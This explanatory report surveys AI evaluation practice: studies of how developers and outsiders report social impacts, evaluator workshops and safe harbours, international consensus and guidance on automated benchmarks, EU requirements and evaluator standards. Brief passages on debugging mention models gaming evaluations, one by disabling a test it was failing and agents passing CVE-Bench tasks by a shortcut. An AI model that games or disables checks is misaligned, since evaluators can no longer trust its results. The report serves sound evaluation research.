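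Eleven of the 12 reported problems with the validity of public tests, such as mislabelled data or conflicting definitions. Eleven also reported that the tests didn't fit their systems. For instance, a dataset might be too generic to resemble customer service chats, or label a sentence as hate speech without recording which group it attacked. Six were uneasy about using any public benchmark, however suitable, because the model might have trained on it. Some of them used good public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones.

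Both counts of eleven may be too high, because the interviewers had a list of seven possible problems and asked about any that a participant hadn't raised. People asked directly whether a test had validity problems may be inclined to say yes. But the same list included problems such as scaling to heavier workloads, and participants still talked mainly about validity and fit.

Some obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the tests. Two participants saw less commercial reason to measure these harms than other harms. Some reported that colleagues saw no value in measuring a harm that nobody knew how to fix. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), the full version of the study, concludes that practitioners often can't use public instruments, though they would like to.

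### Who reports on social impacts

The coalition's largest study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measures how far developers and outsiders cover the seven impacts on the 2023 list. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little context, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the result. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

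First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting averaged 2.64. The first-party figure seems to include results that developers published after release, because release reports alone average about 0.56.

The gap is real, but part of it comes from how the study selected its sources. Reuel and colleagues collected developers' reports regardless of what they covered, so every missing impact scored 0. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each impact, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A developer that reported fully on two of the seven impacts and ignored the others would average 0.86. An academic paper that reported just as fully on one impact would score 3 if, as the search method suggests, only that impact counted. The comparison is good evidence that developers leave a lot out, but much weaker evidence that outsiders write better reports on the impacts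 both cover.

The trend over time doesn't depend on that comparison. Averaging the study's quarterly scores for release reports, weighted by the number of models, gives these figures:

| Year | Models | Environment | Bias | Sensitive content | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
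| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Environmental reporting fell the most. Different developers released models in different years, which could produce a decline by itself, but individual companies also reported less than before. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions of bias for its most recent release in the study. The decline wasn't steady, and in the third quarter of 2025 the bias score rose to 1.1, its highest in more than two years, based on 11 models.

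The interviews suggest why some impacts get more attention than others. Participants said companies test heavily for toxic output because it can embarrass them. One said bias had become "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said firms avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Companies tended to run evaluations only when these helped sell the product or when regulation required them. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the figures. Developers had reported environmental impacts in earlier years, so they evidently knew how to do it.

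Third parties can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. An outsider can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid its moderators. Just 15 of the 186 release reports included any information on the labour of preparing data and moderating content, and third parties published almost nothing on it. Reuel and colleagues therefore ask for rules that make developers disclose such facts, standard templates, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, public tools for reporting energy and computing use, and steady funding for outside evaluators. They also warn that publicising the gaps might lead developers to comply superficially, and that new requirements could burden small organisations most.

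The study rates detail rather than quality, so a thorough description of a poor bias test would still score 3. The paper discloses that some coalition members had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

### San Diego, 2025 and 2026

On 8 December 2025 the coalition held a workshop in San Diego with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of California, San Diego. EvalEval's announcement, *Evaluating AI in Practice*, reports 121 attendees and lists the organisers' themes rather than findings. The three themes were statistical methods for measuring uncertainty and estimating underlying abilities, social questions such as how evaluators select tasks, and the interpretation of results.

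There is good reason for statisticians and social scientists to work on evaluation together. Adding items to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs would narrow the error bars on their scores, but it could not settle whether something has to help keep a group in a lower position to count as a stereotype. An agreed definition of stereotyping is also of little use if the test has so few items that the ranking of models is mostly luck.

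The coalition returned to San Diego on 4 July 2026 for an afternoon at ACL, the main conference on language processing. According to MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations*, a notice from a German research centre, the programme included a panel on how developers design and use evaluations while building models, and a shared task in which participants helped build the standard database of results.

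The workshop series was about social impact in 2023, but in 2026 social impact came last in a list of topics that began with methodology, measurement theory, infrastructure and cost. This change led to the database and has been useful to anyone who compares benchmark scores. Every Eval Ever could record an energy figure without much trouble, but its format was designed for scores and has no natural place for some other impacts on the original list, such as moderators' working conditions.

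### Independence and legal protection for evaluators

Two months before the Vancouver meeting, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop on third-party evaluation with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a summary that separates "areas of agreement among many speakers" from what individual speakers said. Many speakers agreed on the need for stronger legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, more standardised and better coordinated evaluation processes, and shared terminology.

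The protection they wanted is called a safe harbour. Testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may require breaking its terms of use, and the company could respond by closing the tester's account or suing. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to do either if the tester acts in good faith. Software security already has such protections, along with rewards for people who report flaws.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, argued for independent evaluation in the keynote. She objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", so the results may be biased and may not apply in other settings. She also thought AI would be harder to test than ordinary software. The same prompt can produce different replies, and it is difficult to say precisely what harm a reply has done or what caused it.

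Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, noted that researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software follow established rules about whom to tell and when. If the flaw is in a language model that many companies use through an online service, he said, it isn't clear whether to tell the developer, the companies or both. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who helped organise the Vancouver workshop, proposed a procedure for reporting AI flaws. It includes a step for adjudicating disputes, which makes sense because a developer may deny that a biased answer is a flaw.

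Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that as the number of outside evaluators grows, nobody has a clear way to tell which of them are trustworthy, or in which subjects. The concern is reasonable, but if developers make that judgement themselves, they are choosing who evaluates them.

A safe harbour would help someone who probes a public chatbot for bias or security holes, but it would not give them access to facts such as the developer's electricity bill. The coalition's study recommends rules that would make developers disclose that kind of information.

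### How benchmarks produce progress

EurIPS, a conference in Copenhagen, held a workshop on benchmarks on 6 December 2025. The organisers write in their call for papers that researchers "still know little about how and why benchmarks promote scientific progress". Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmark rankings are more dependable than scores, gave the opening remarks.

It is surprising that so little is known about benchmarks, given that machine learning has relied on them since the 1980s. In theory, when thousands of researchers tune their systems to one test set, those systems should do well only on that test. This doesn't seem to have happened with ImageNet, since the same systems ranked in the same order on a new dataset. Two questions in the EurIPS call are what keeps results reliable when people reuse a test, and what happens when models influence the data used to test later models.

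Gaël Varoquaux, one of the speakers, contrasted the rapid progress that accompanied trial and error on benchmarks in vision and language with the slow progress in medical imaging and in learning from tables of data. Benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the rapid progress. Judging by the title of his talk, he attributes part of the difference to small datasets.

If the rapid progress came from many teams competing on one public test, a reform that replaces that test with hundreds of specialised ones could remove the cause of the progress. Little would be lost if the progress came from large datasets and cheap computing instead.

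The next large workshop on these questions, at NeurIPS in Sydney, is due on 11 or 12 December 2026. ACTION's *Can We Trust AI Evaluation?*, a notice from a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reproduces the call. The organisers write that people often assume evaluations are trustworthy without showing it, and they invite papers on uncertainty, contamination, model judges and the auditing of systems whose workings outsiders can't see. Most of this would have been familiar to participants in Vancouver. The call gives more attention than earlier ones to whether benchmarks cover the right subjects, since coding and mathematics have many and banking compliance and non-Western cultures have few. It also gives more attention to when test evidence is strong enough to justify deploying a system.

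### Common standards or tests fitted to context

Participants at nearly every workshop asked for standards, and at several some also said that standard tests don't work. A workshop held in October 2024 by two non-profits, Partnership on AI and MLCommons, favoured fitting tests to their context. *AI Safety in Practice*, Partnership on AI's summary of the discussion, reports that participants saw limits to any "one-size-fits-all" approach. Companies that train models, companies that adapt them and companies that build them into products each need different tests. Other meetings have leaned towards standards. The Center for Global Development (CGD) brought together 30 experts in December 2025 because it feared that funders and the organisations they pay would produce studies nobody could compare. The meeting aimed to agree on a vocabulary, a playbook and a basic standard for evaluating applications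 of generative AI.

Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what would be standardised. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), another of the Vancouver posters, proposes seven choices that anyone designing an evaluation has to make: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the metric and the scoring method. The paper applies this list to a hypothetical fairness test and to three real tests of biological threats.

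Suppose one team asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions about viruses, and another watches beginners use the model for several weeks. The tests share almost no content, but a reader with all seven entries for each can see that only the second studies people over time. A shared format for describing tests therefore leaves evaluators free to fit each test to its context, so the participants who complained about generic datasets would have no reason to object to it.

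The harder disagreement is about scores. At EurIPS, José Hernández-Orallo argued that evaluators should use general scales to rate how much each question demands of abilities such as knowledge or reasoning. A model's results then show what level of each demand it can meet. If a model handles reasoning up to level 4 but knowledge only up to level 2, evaluators could predict that it will probably fail an easy-looking question about an obscure law. According to his abstract, the method predicts results on new questions well, and the scales don't saturate as average scores do. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued at the same workshop that existing methods predict little about real-world outcomes, and that evaluation has to include the settings where people use a system.

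Both could be right about different constructs. A mathematics question requires much the same abilities wherever someone asks it, so a general scale is plausible for mathematics. How offensive a sentence is depends on who reads it and where, so anyone building a single scale would have to treat one group's judgement as everyone's.

### Technical repair or wider participation

The founders of the EvalEval coalition believe that evaluations work better when many kinds of people agree on them. The coalition writes that its experience has shown this, but it doesn't describe a comparison. The argument for participation is strongest where a test depends on a contested definition. Wallach and colleagues want definitions written down partly so that people without technical training can dispute them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Evaluating GenAI Evaluations*, a German project that works with the coalition,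 goes further, holding that evaluations help to create what counts as performance and harm. If so, whoever designs the tests has power that better statistics would not reduce.

Participation also has drawbacks, described most sharply by people who support it. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, ask what participants get in return. They imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist whom a technology company pays once to label photographs of cultural objects so that its image generator will depict them accurately. The company then puts the improved model behind a paywall, and Thuy's community has to pay for an improvement that depended on its own labour.

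The promised benefits may also fail to reach people who never use the model. More accurate pictures of Vietnamese life in advertisements won't necessarily improve anyone's circumstances. A textbook publisher that can generate convincing pictures may stop paying Vietnamese advisers, and others may use such pictures to impersonate people. Taking part in these projects can also be unpleasant, since many ask members of a group to look at demeaning images of that group.

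The case is invented, and Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on their own experience of such projects. They want companies to keep consulting communities, but to be honest about who will benefit and to give participants lasting ownership or control. Their argument counts against one-off consultation, but it doesn't undermine most of the case for participation. It also means a benchmark maker can't answer a complaint about bias simply by reporting how many people from a group took part.

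Many faults need no consultation to identify, such as a harness that cuts off a model's replies or an answer key that gives the wrong answer to a physics problem. Fixing such faults and widening participation compete mainly for money and for places on a programme.

### Open or protected tests

Workshop participants also disagree about openness, sometimes at the same event. One of the coalition's first goals was to publish many more evaluations openly, especially for audio and video. But half of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed distrusted public benchmarks because models may have trained on them. Participants in the October 2024 meeting with MLCommons also discussed holding back part of a test so that developers couldn't train on all of it.

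A private test protects against contamination, but if every company writes its own, outsiders can't compare the results or find the errors. Chowdhury criticised a similar arrangement, in which companies write and grade their own tests. Holding back part of a shared test avoids this problem only if someone other than the developer keeps the hidden part. Even practitioners who won't run public tests can use them as models for their own, as some of those interviewed did.

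Contamination is a reason to hide test questions and answers, but not the other information that evaluators want from developers. Publishing how much electricity a model's training used or how much its moderators earned can't inflate its test scores. Companies may have other reasons, commercial or legal, to withhold those facts.

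## Agreement among governments, laboratories and auditors

Researchers at a workshop can only recommend practices to laboratories. Governments have more influence because they buy AI systems, regulate them and run their own testing institutes. Since November 2024, some governments have worked together on testing through a network that they first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

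### Eight areas of consensus and five open questions

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, hosted the meeting, and people from AI companies and technical organisations took part. The network published the results in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus.

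| Area | What the members agree on |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they design or run a test |
| Transparency | Reports should explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work |
| Elicitation | Prompts and settings should suit the aim, whether that is best-case or typical performance |
| Quality assurance | Even evaluators with little money should check their results, for example by reading transcripts |
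| Separate reporting | A report should describe each evaluation individually, including its elicitation |
| Plain findings | Non-specialists should be able to understand the main results |
| Validity | Results should include uncertainty estimates, and tests should take account of real use |
| Languages and cultures | Evaluators should consider whether performance and safeguards hold across languages and cultures |

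Most of these recommendations, such as setting clear objectives, are hard to oppose. Separate reporting is harder for developers because it rules out a single average like OLMo 2's safety score.

The members agree that evaluators should be transparent, but they left open what information evaluators should share. They also agree that report templates help, but people at the meeting couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be. A third open question is what to prioritise when time and money are short.

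The fourth is whether evaluations should use risk models. A risk model is a theory of how the quality being tested could lead to real harm. For a test of hacking ability, the theory might be that an unskilled attacker uses the AI to break into a hospital's network. An evaluator with this theory would know that finding a security flaw isn't enough, because the attacker also has to exploit it. Some people at the meeting pointed out that many evaluations, such as runs of public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk at all.

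Lastly, the members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems and not only the models inside them, but they haven't settled on a method.

UK AISI attributes the eight areas to the network's members and the open questions to discussions between members and the AI industry. The list is therefore an agreement among governments. Laboratories took part in the discussions, but the list doesn't commit them to anything.

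The United States describes the result more cautiously than the United Kingdom does. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and limits it to automated evaluations. It also lists promoting practices that "reflect American values" among the country's aims in the network, so governments can evidently agree on how to run tests while having different reasons for running them.

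### The guidance from Seoul

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is for third-party evaluators, including new ones, who run existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically.

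The first step is to decide what the evaluation is for, because the purpose can determine which model looks better. The network gives the example of a hiring tool, which may need high recall (finding most of the strong candidates) or high precision (picking few weak ones). Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. Model A picks 150 people, of whom 90 are strong, and model B picks 60, of whom 54 are strong. A has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%, while B has a recall of 54% and a precision of 90%. A firm that can interview 150 people should use A, and one that has time for only 60 should use B. Neither firm could learn this from overall accuracy, which is 93% for A and 95% for B.

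Next, evaluators define the construct, its scope and its parts, much as Bean and colleagues recommend. They then survey public benchmarks and record whether each measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. They also check each benchmark's difficulty, size and risk of contamination, and read some of its items where they can.

The network warns that automatic grading can influence what evaluators choose to measure. Someone who wants to test medical advice, for example, may instead test whether a model can pick the right drug from four options, because software can grade that. The test may then leave out whether the model would have asked about allergies, which is harder to score. The network therefore asks evaluators to justify using automatic grading and to compare the automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

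The evaluators then design the procedure, including elicitation, and write the code. They should record whether safeguards were on and which company served the model, since providers can run the same model differently. Some use quantisation, which saves computing power by storing the model's numbers less precisely but can weaken the model. Evaluators should start with small runs to catch bugs early, and keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions.

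The last step is debugging. A model may have searched for the answers online or disabled a test it was failing. The evaluators may have unknowingly tested a degraded copy of the model. To catch this, the network suggests comparing results on the exploratory items with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

That check is weak, because the network also suggests using only two to five exploratory items. A model that normally answers 90% of items correctly will get at least four out of five right about 92% of the time. If a bad set-up cuts its accuracy to 70%, it will still do so 53% of the time. An evaluator would need many more items to notice even a drop this large.

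The check may also make outside evaluators less independent. If contamination has inflated the developer's score, a careful outsider will get a lower score and then look for a mistake in their own work. But an outsider whose mistake produces a score matching the developer's won't look for it. Evaluators would avoid this bias by reading a sample of transcripts whatever score they get.

### What the guidance leaves out

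The guidance covers neither how to build a new test nor how to interpret the results of an existing one. It also excludes several kinds of evaluation:

- tests of agents
- red-teaming, in which testers try to get round a system's safeguards
- assessments that need expert judges
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave
- human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task
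- open-world evaluations, such as the experiment with the iPhone app

The network says that much of its advice also applies to agents, and it plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance. For some of the excluded types, it refers readers to other work, including the studies by Rabanser, Zhu and Kapoor and their colleagues.

A short first document for new evaluators has to omit some things, but the lack of guidance on interpretation matters. An evaluator could follow every step, get a score of 72% with a sound confidence interval, and still have no help deciding whether that score supports the claim that a system is ready for use. The document also omits propensity tests, which limits its advice on evaluation awareness, since such awareness matters most in tests of behaviour.

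NIST began to fill one of the gaps in November 2026, when it published draft practices for uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence) and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. The network had already pointed evaluators to advice on such studies from RAND, an American research organisation.

### Answers from Singapore, Canada and France

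Three members have each published an answer to one of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them.

Singapore's institute addressed how to test systems. It recommends identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, and collecting data that represent real use. Its measures cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. For example, if an airline's assistant refunds the right amount without checking the customer's identity, it would pass a test based only on the refund. The institute also recommends combining fixed rules, model judges and human graders. In this example, a rule could check the amount, and a person or a model judge could read the conversation.

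Canada's institute argued for openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous details, in the paper for the AAIMES Network.

France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. It then advises them to start with a light test and go deeper only if the test finds something.

Suppose a hospital will buy a system only if it answers at least 90% of a certain kind of question correctly. If the system gets 30 out of 50 right in a small trial, the 95% interval is about 46% to 74%, and the hospital can stop testing. If it gets 44 right, the interval is about 79% to 97%, so a larger test is worth paying for.

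This approach works less well for rare dangers. If a system does something harmful in 1% of conversations, a trial of 50 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it.

Individual institutes wrote these papers, so the papers aren't network policy. The network's own guidance, completed at about the same time, still leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritise and whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. None of the three papers is about risk models or the flexibility of report templates.

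### NIST AI 800-2

The network's guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released these voluntary practices as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems.

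The first two of the draft's three parts, on choosing benchmarks for an objective and on running the evaluation, correspond to the main parts of the network's guidance. The guidance has nothing matching the third part, on analysing and reporting results, so evaluators who want a complete procedure need both documents.

NIST doesn't appear to have finished AI 800-2. The network's guidance of July 2026 still linked to the initial draft, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. That list doesn't show the January draft either, so it is weak evidence.

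In its request for comments, NIST asked which of the practices were established and which were only emerging, which suggests that it didn't regard all of them as settled. NIST doesn't plan to publish the replies, though they may be subject to public disclosure. Some senders, including researchers at Princeton University, have released their own. Unless a laboratory has done the same, readers have no easy way to find out what it asked NIST to change.

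### Requirements in the European Union

The European Union has gone further than voluntary advice to evaluators with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

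Internal validity means the result reflects the model's performance and not a fault in the test. If a harness cuts off half of a model's replies, the low score has poor internal validity. Reproducibility means another team could get the same result. Internal and external validity can conflict. Turning off internet access stops a model from looking up the answers, but it makes the test less like ordinary use, in which many models can search the web.

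The Code binds only developers who choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter applies to those whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced general-purpose models. If the developer of such a model doesn't sign, it must still evaluate the model under the Act, but can show compliance in another way. The Code doesn't bind outside evaluators directly, but developers who must meet its standard have a reason to demand the same of the evaluators they hire.

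Construct validity isn't one of the three named qualities, and a test could have all three without it. The software that used the cost of health care to measure patients' needs is an example. A team could predict cost without technical errors, confirm the predictions in real hospitals, and have another team repeat the work, but the software would still be measuring cost instead of need.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that may promote the same three qualities, in uplift studies as well as benchmarks. The practices cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation.

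The EU's AI Office also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI found that there was no clear way to tell which evaluators to trust, and an agreed set of qualifications would provide one.

### The evaluators' own standard

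Independent evaluators have formed the AI Evaluator Forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), its founding members are Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego.

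The standard, *AEF-1: Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations*, covers the terms on which evaluators work, while the network's guidance covers how they run a test. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, which gives it some official weight but doesn't make it a legal requirement.

In September 2026 the forum published its demands in an open letter. DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), a short news item that its publisher labels as machine-written, reports that the forum asked laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI to give evaluators the same access as employees to data, systems and premises. The forum also asked that evaluators have a direct line to the company's board, freedom to publish their findings, and legal protection from retaliation. The item names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among dozens of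 expert supporters, and says that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had expressed support for placing evaluators inside companies.

Access on this scale would let outsiders see training data and settings that developers usually keep to themselves. But an evaluator who works in a company's offices every day may come to share its outlook, or may hesitate to upset the people who control access. Evaluators therefore need the right to publish without permission at least as much as they need access.

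Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* starts from the fact that some laboratories have already promised access to their operations. The title makes a fair point, because an evaluator with full access can still use a benchmark with wrong answer keys or test for the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed outside assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. For instance, a company might pay for a narrow test of one danger and then cite it when asked about another.

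### Experts rating practices in rounds

In a Delphi study, experts rate a set of proposals, see a summary of the others' ratings, and then rate the proposals again. The ratings are usually anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. In a 2026 Delphi study of AI evaluation, 121 participants in four groups considered 32 practices and reached consensus on 27. The groups disagreed about piloting (trying out an evaluation before the main run) and about having outsiders check that an evaluation is ready.

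The meaning of a figure like 27 out of 32 depends on the threshold for consensus and on whether it applies to each group or to all participants together. Suppose a practice needs the support of 75% of all participants. With 121 participants, 91 votes are enough, so a practice can pass with 30 people against it. Four equal groups would have about 30 members each, so a practice could pass even if one whole group rejected it. If that group were the developers, the practice might never be used. Requiring 75% support in each group would prevent this, but fewer practices would pass.

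One plausible reason for the split is that these two practices burden some groups more than others. Both add work before a test can begin. An outside check also gives someone else a say in when the test begins, which is a bigger problem for a developer about to release a model than for a government waiting for the result.

The governments in the network have already endorsed something close to both practices. Their guidance recommends small runs before the full one. Its glossary calls preregistration best practice and says it includes review and approval of the planned experiments before evaluators start work on the model. It doesn't require the reviewers to be outsiders, which may be the more contentious part.

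The amount of agreement also depends on which practices experts are asked to rate. *Evaluation Cards* mentions a Delphi study on evaluation standards that was under way in June 2026 and may be the same one. Its organisers were asking experts for feedback on the findings of a systematic literature review, which they acknowledge relied on highly cited work and may have underrepresented new or marginal views. If the practices are already popular, experts will probably approve of most of them.

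### Whether the agreed practices work, and whether anyone follows them

The agreement among these documents is less impressive because their writers did not work separately. NIST's centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST writes that the consensus reflects many of the centre's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The network's guidance then built on AI 800-2. RAND helped to found the evaluators' forum and also wrote the advice on uplift studies that the network recommends. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of NIST's centre, was due to speak at the forum's launch. Specialists in a small field naturally work together, but they may also share mistakes.

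Expert endorsement is still some evidence, because these experts have run many evaluations and seen them fail. But it shows only what they believe will help, and experts can misjudge a test's quality, as did those who rechecked a sample of FrontierMath problems.

Some of the agreed practices have more than endorsement to support them. Zhu and colleagues discovered, with the help of reading the results of trial runs, that agents were passing CVE-Bench tasks by a shortcut. Keeping separate items for the final score has a sound statistical basis. The case for report templates and plain summaries is weaker, since Dhar and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that their own format helps readers.

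To test the guidance as a whole, researchers could ask 40 teams to evaluate the same system for the same purpose, with half of them, chosen at random, following the guidance. If those 20 teams' scores were closer to one another than the other teams' scores were, the guidance would have improved reliability. To show that it had also improved validity, their scores would have to better predict how the system later performed in use. If the guidance led all 20 teams to the same flawed benchmark, their scores would agree closely but still be wrong.

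Evidence about compliance is also thin. The closest available is the June 2026 audit in *Evaluation Cards*, in which nearly all the results checked lacked at least one basic setting. The network's members had already agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but the network had not yet issued its guidance. Many of the results were also older than the February consensus or came from people with no connection to the network. The audit therefore describes the situation the guidance was meant to improve. A second audit with the same definitions, limited to evaluations run after July 2026, could show whether reporting has changed, though any improvement might have other causes.
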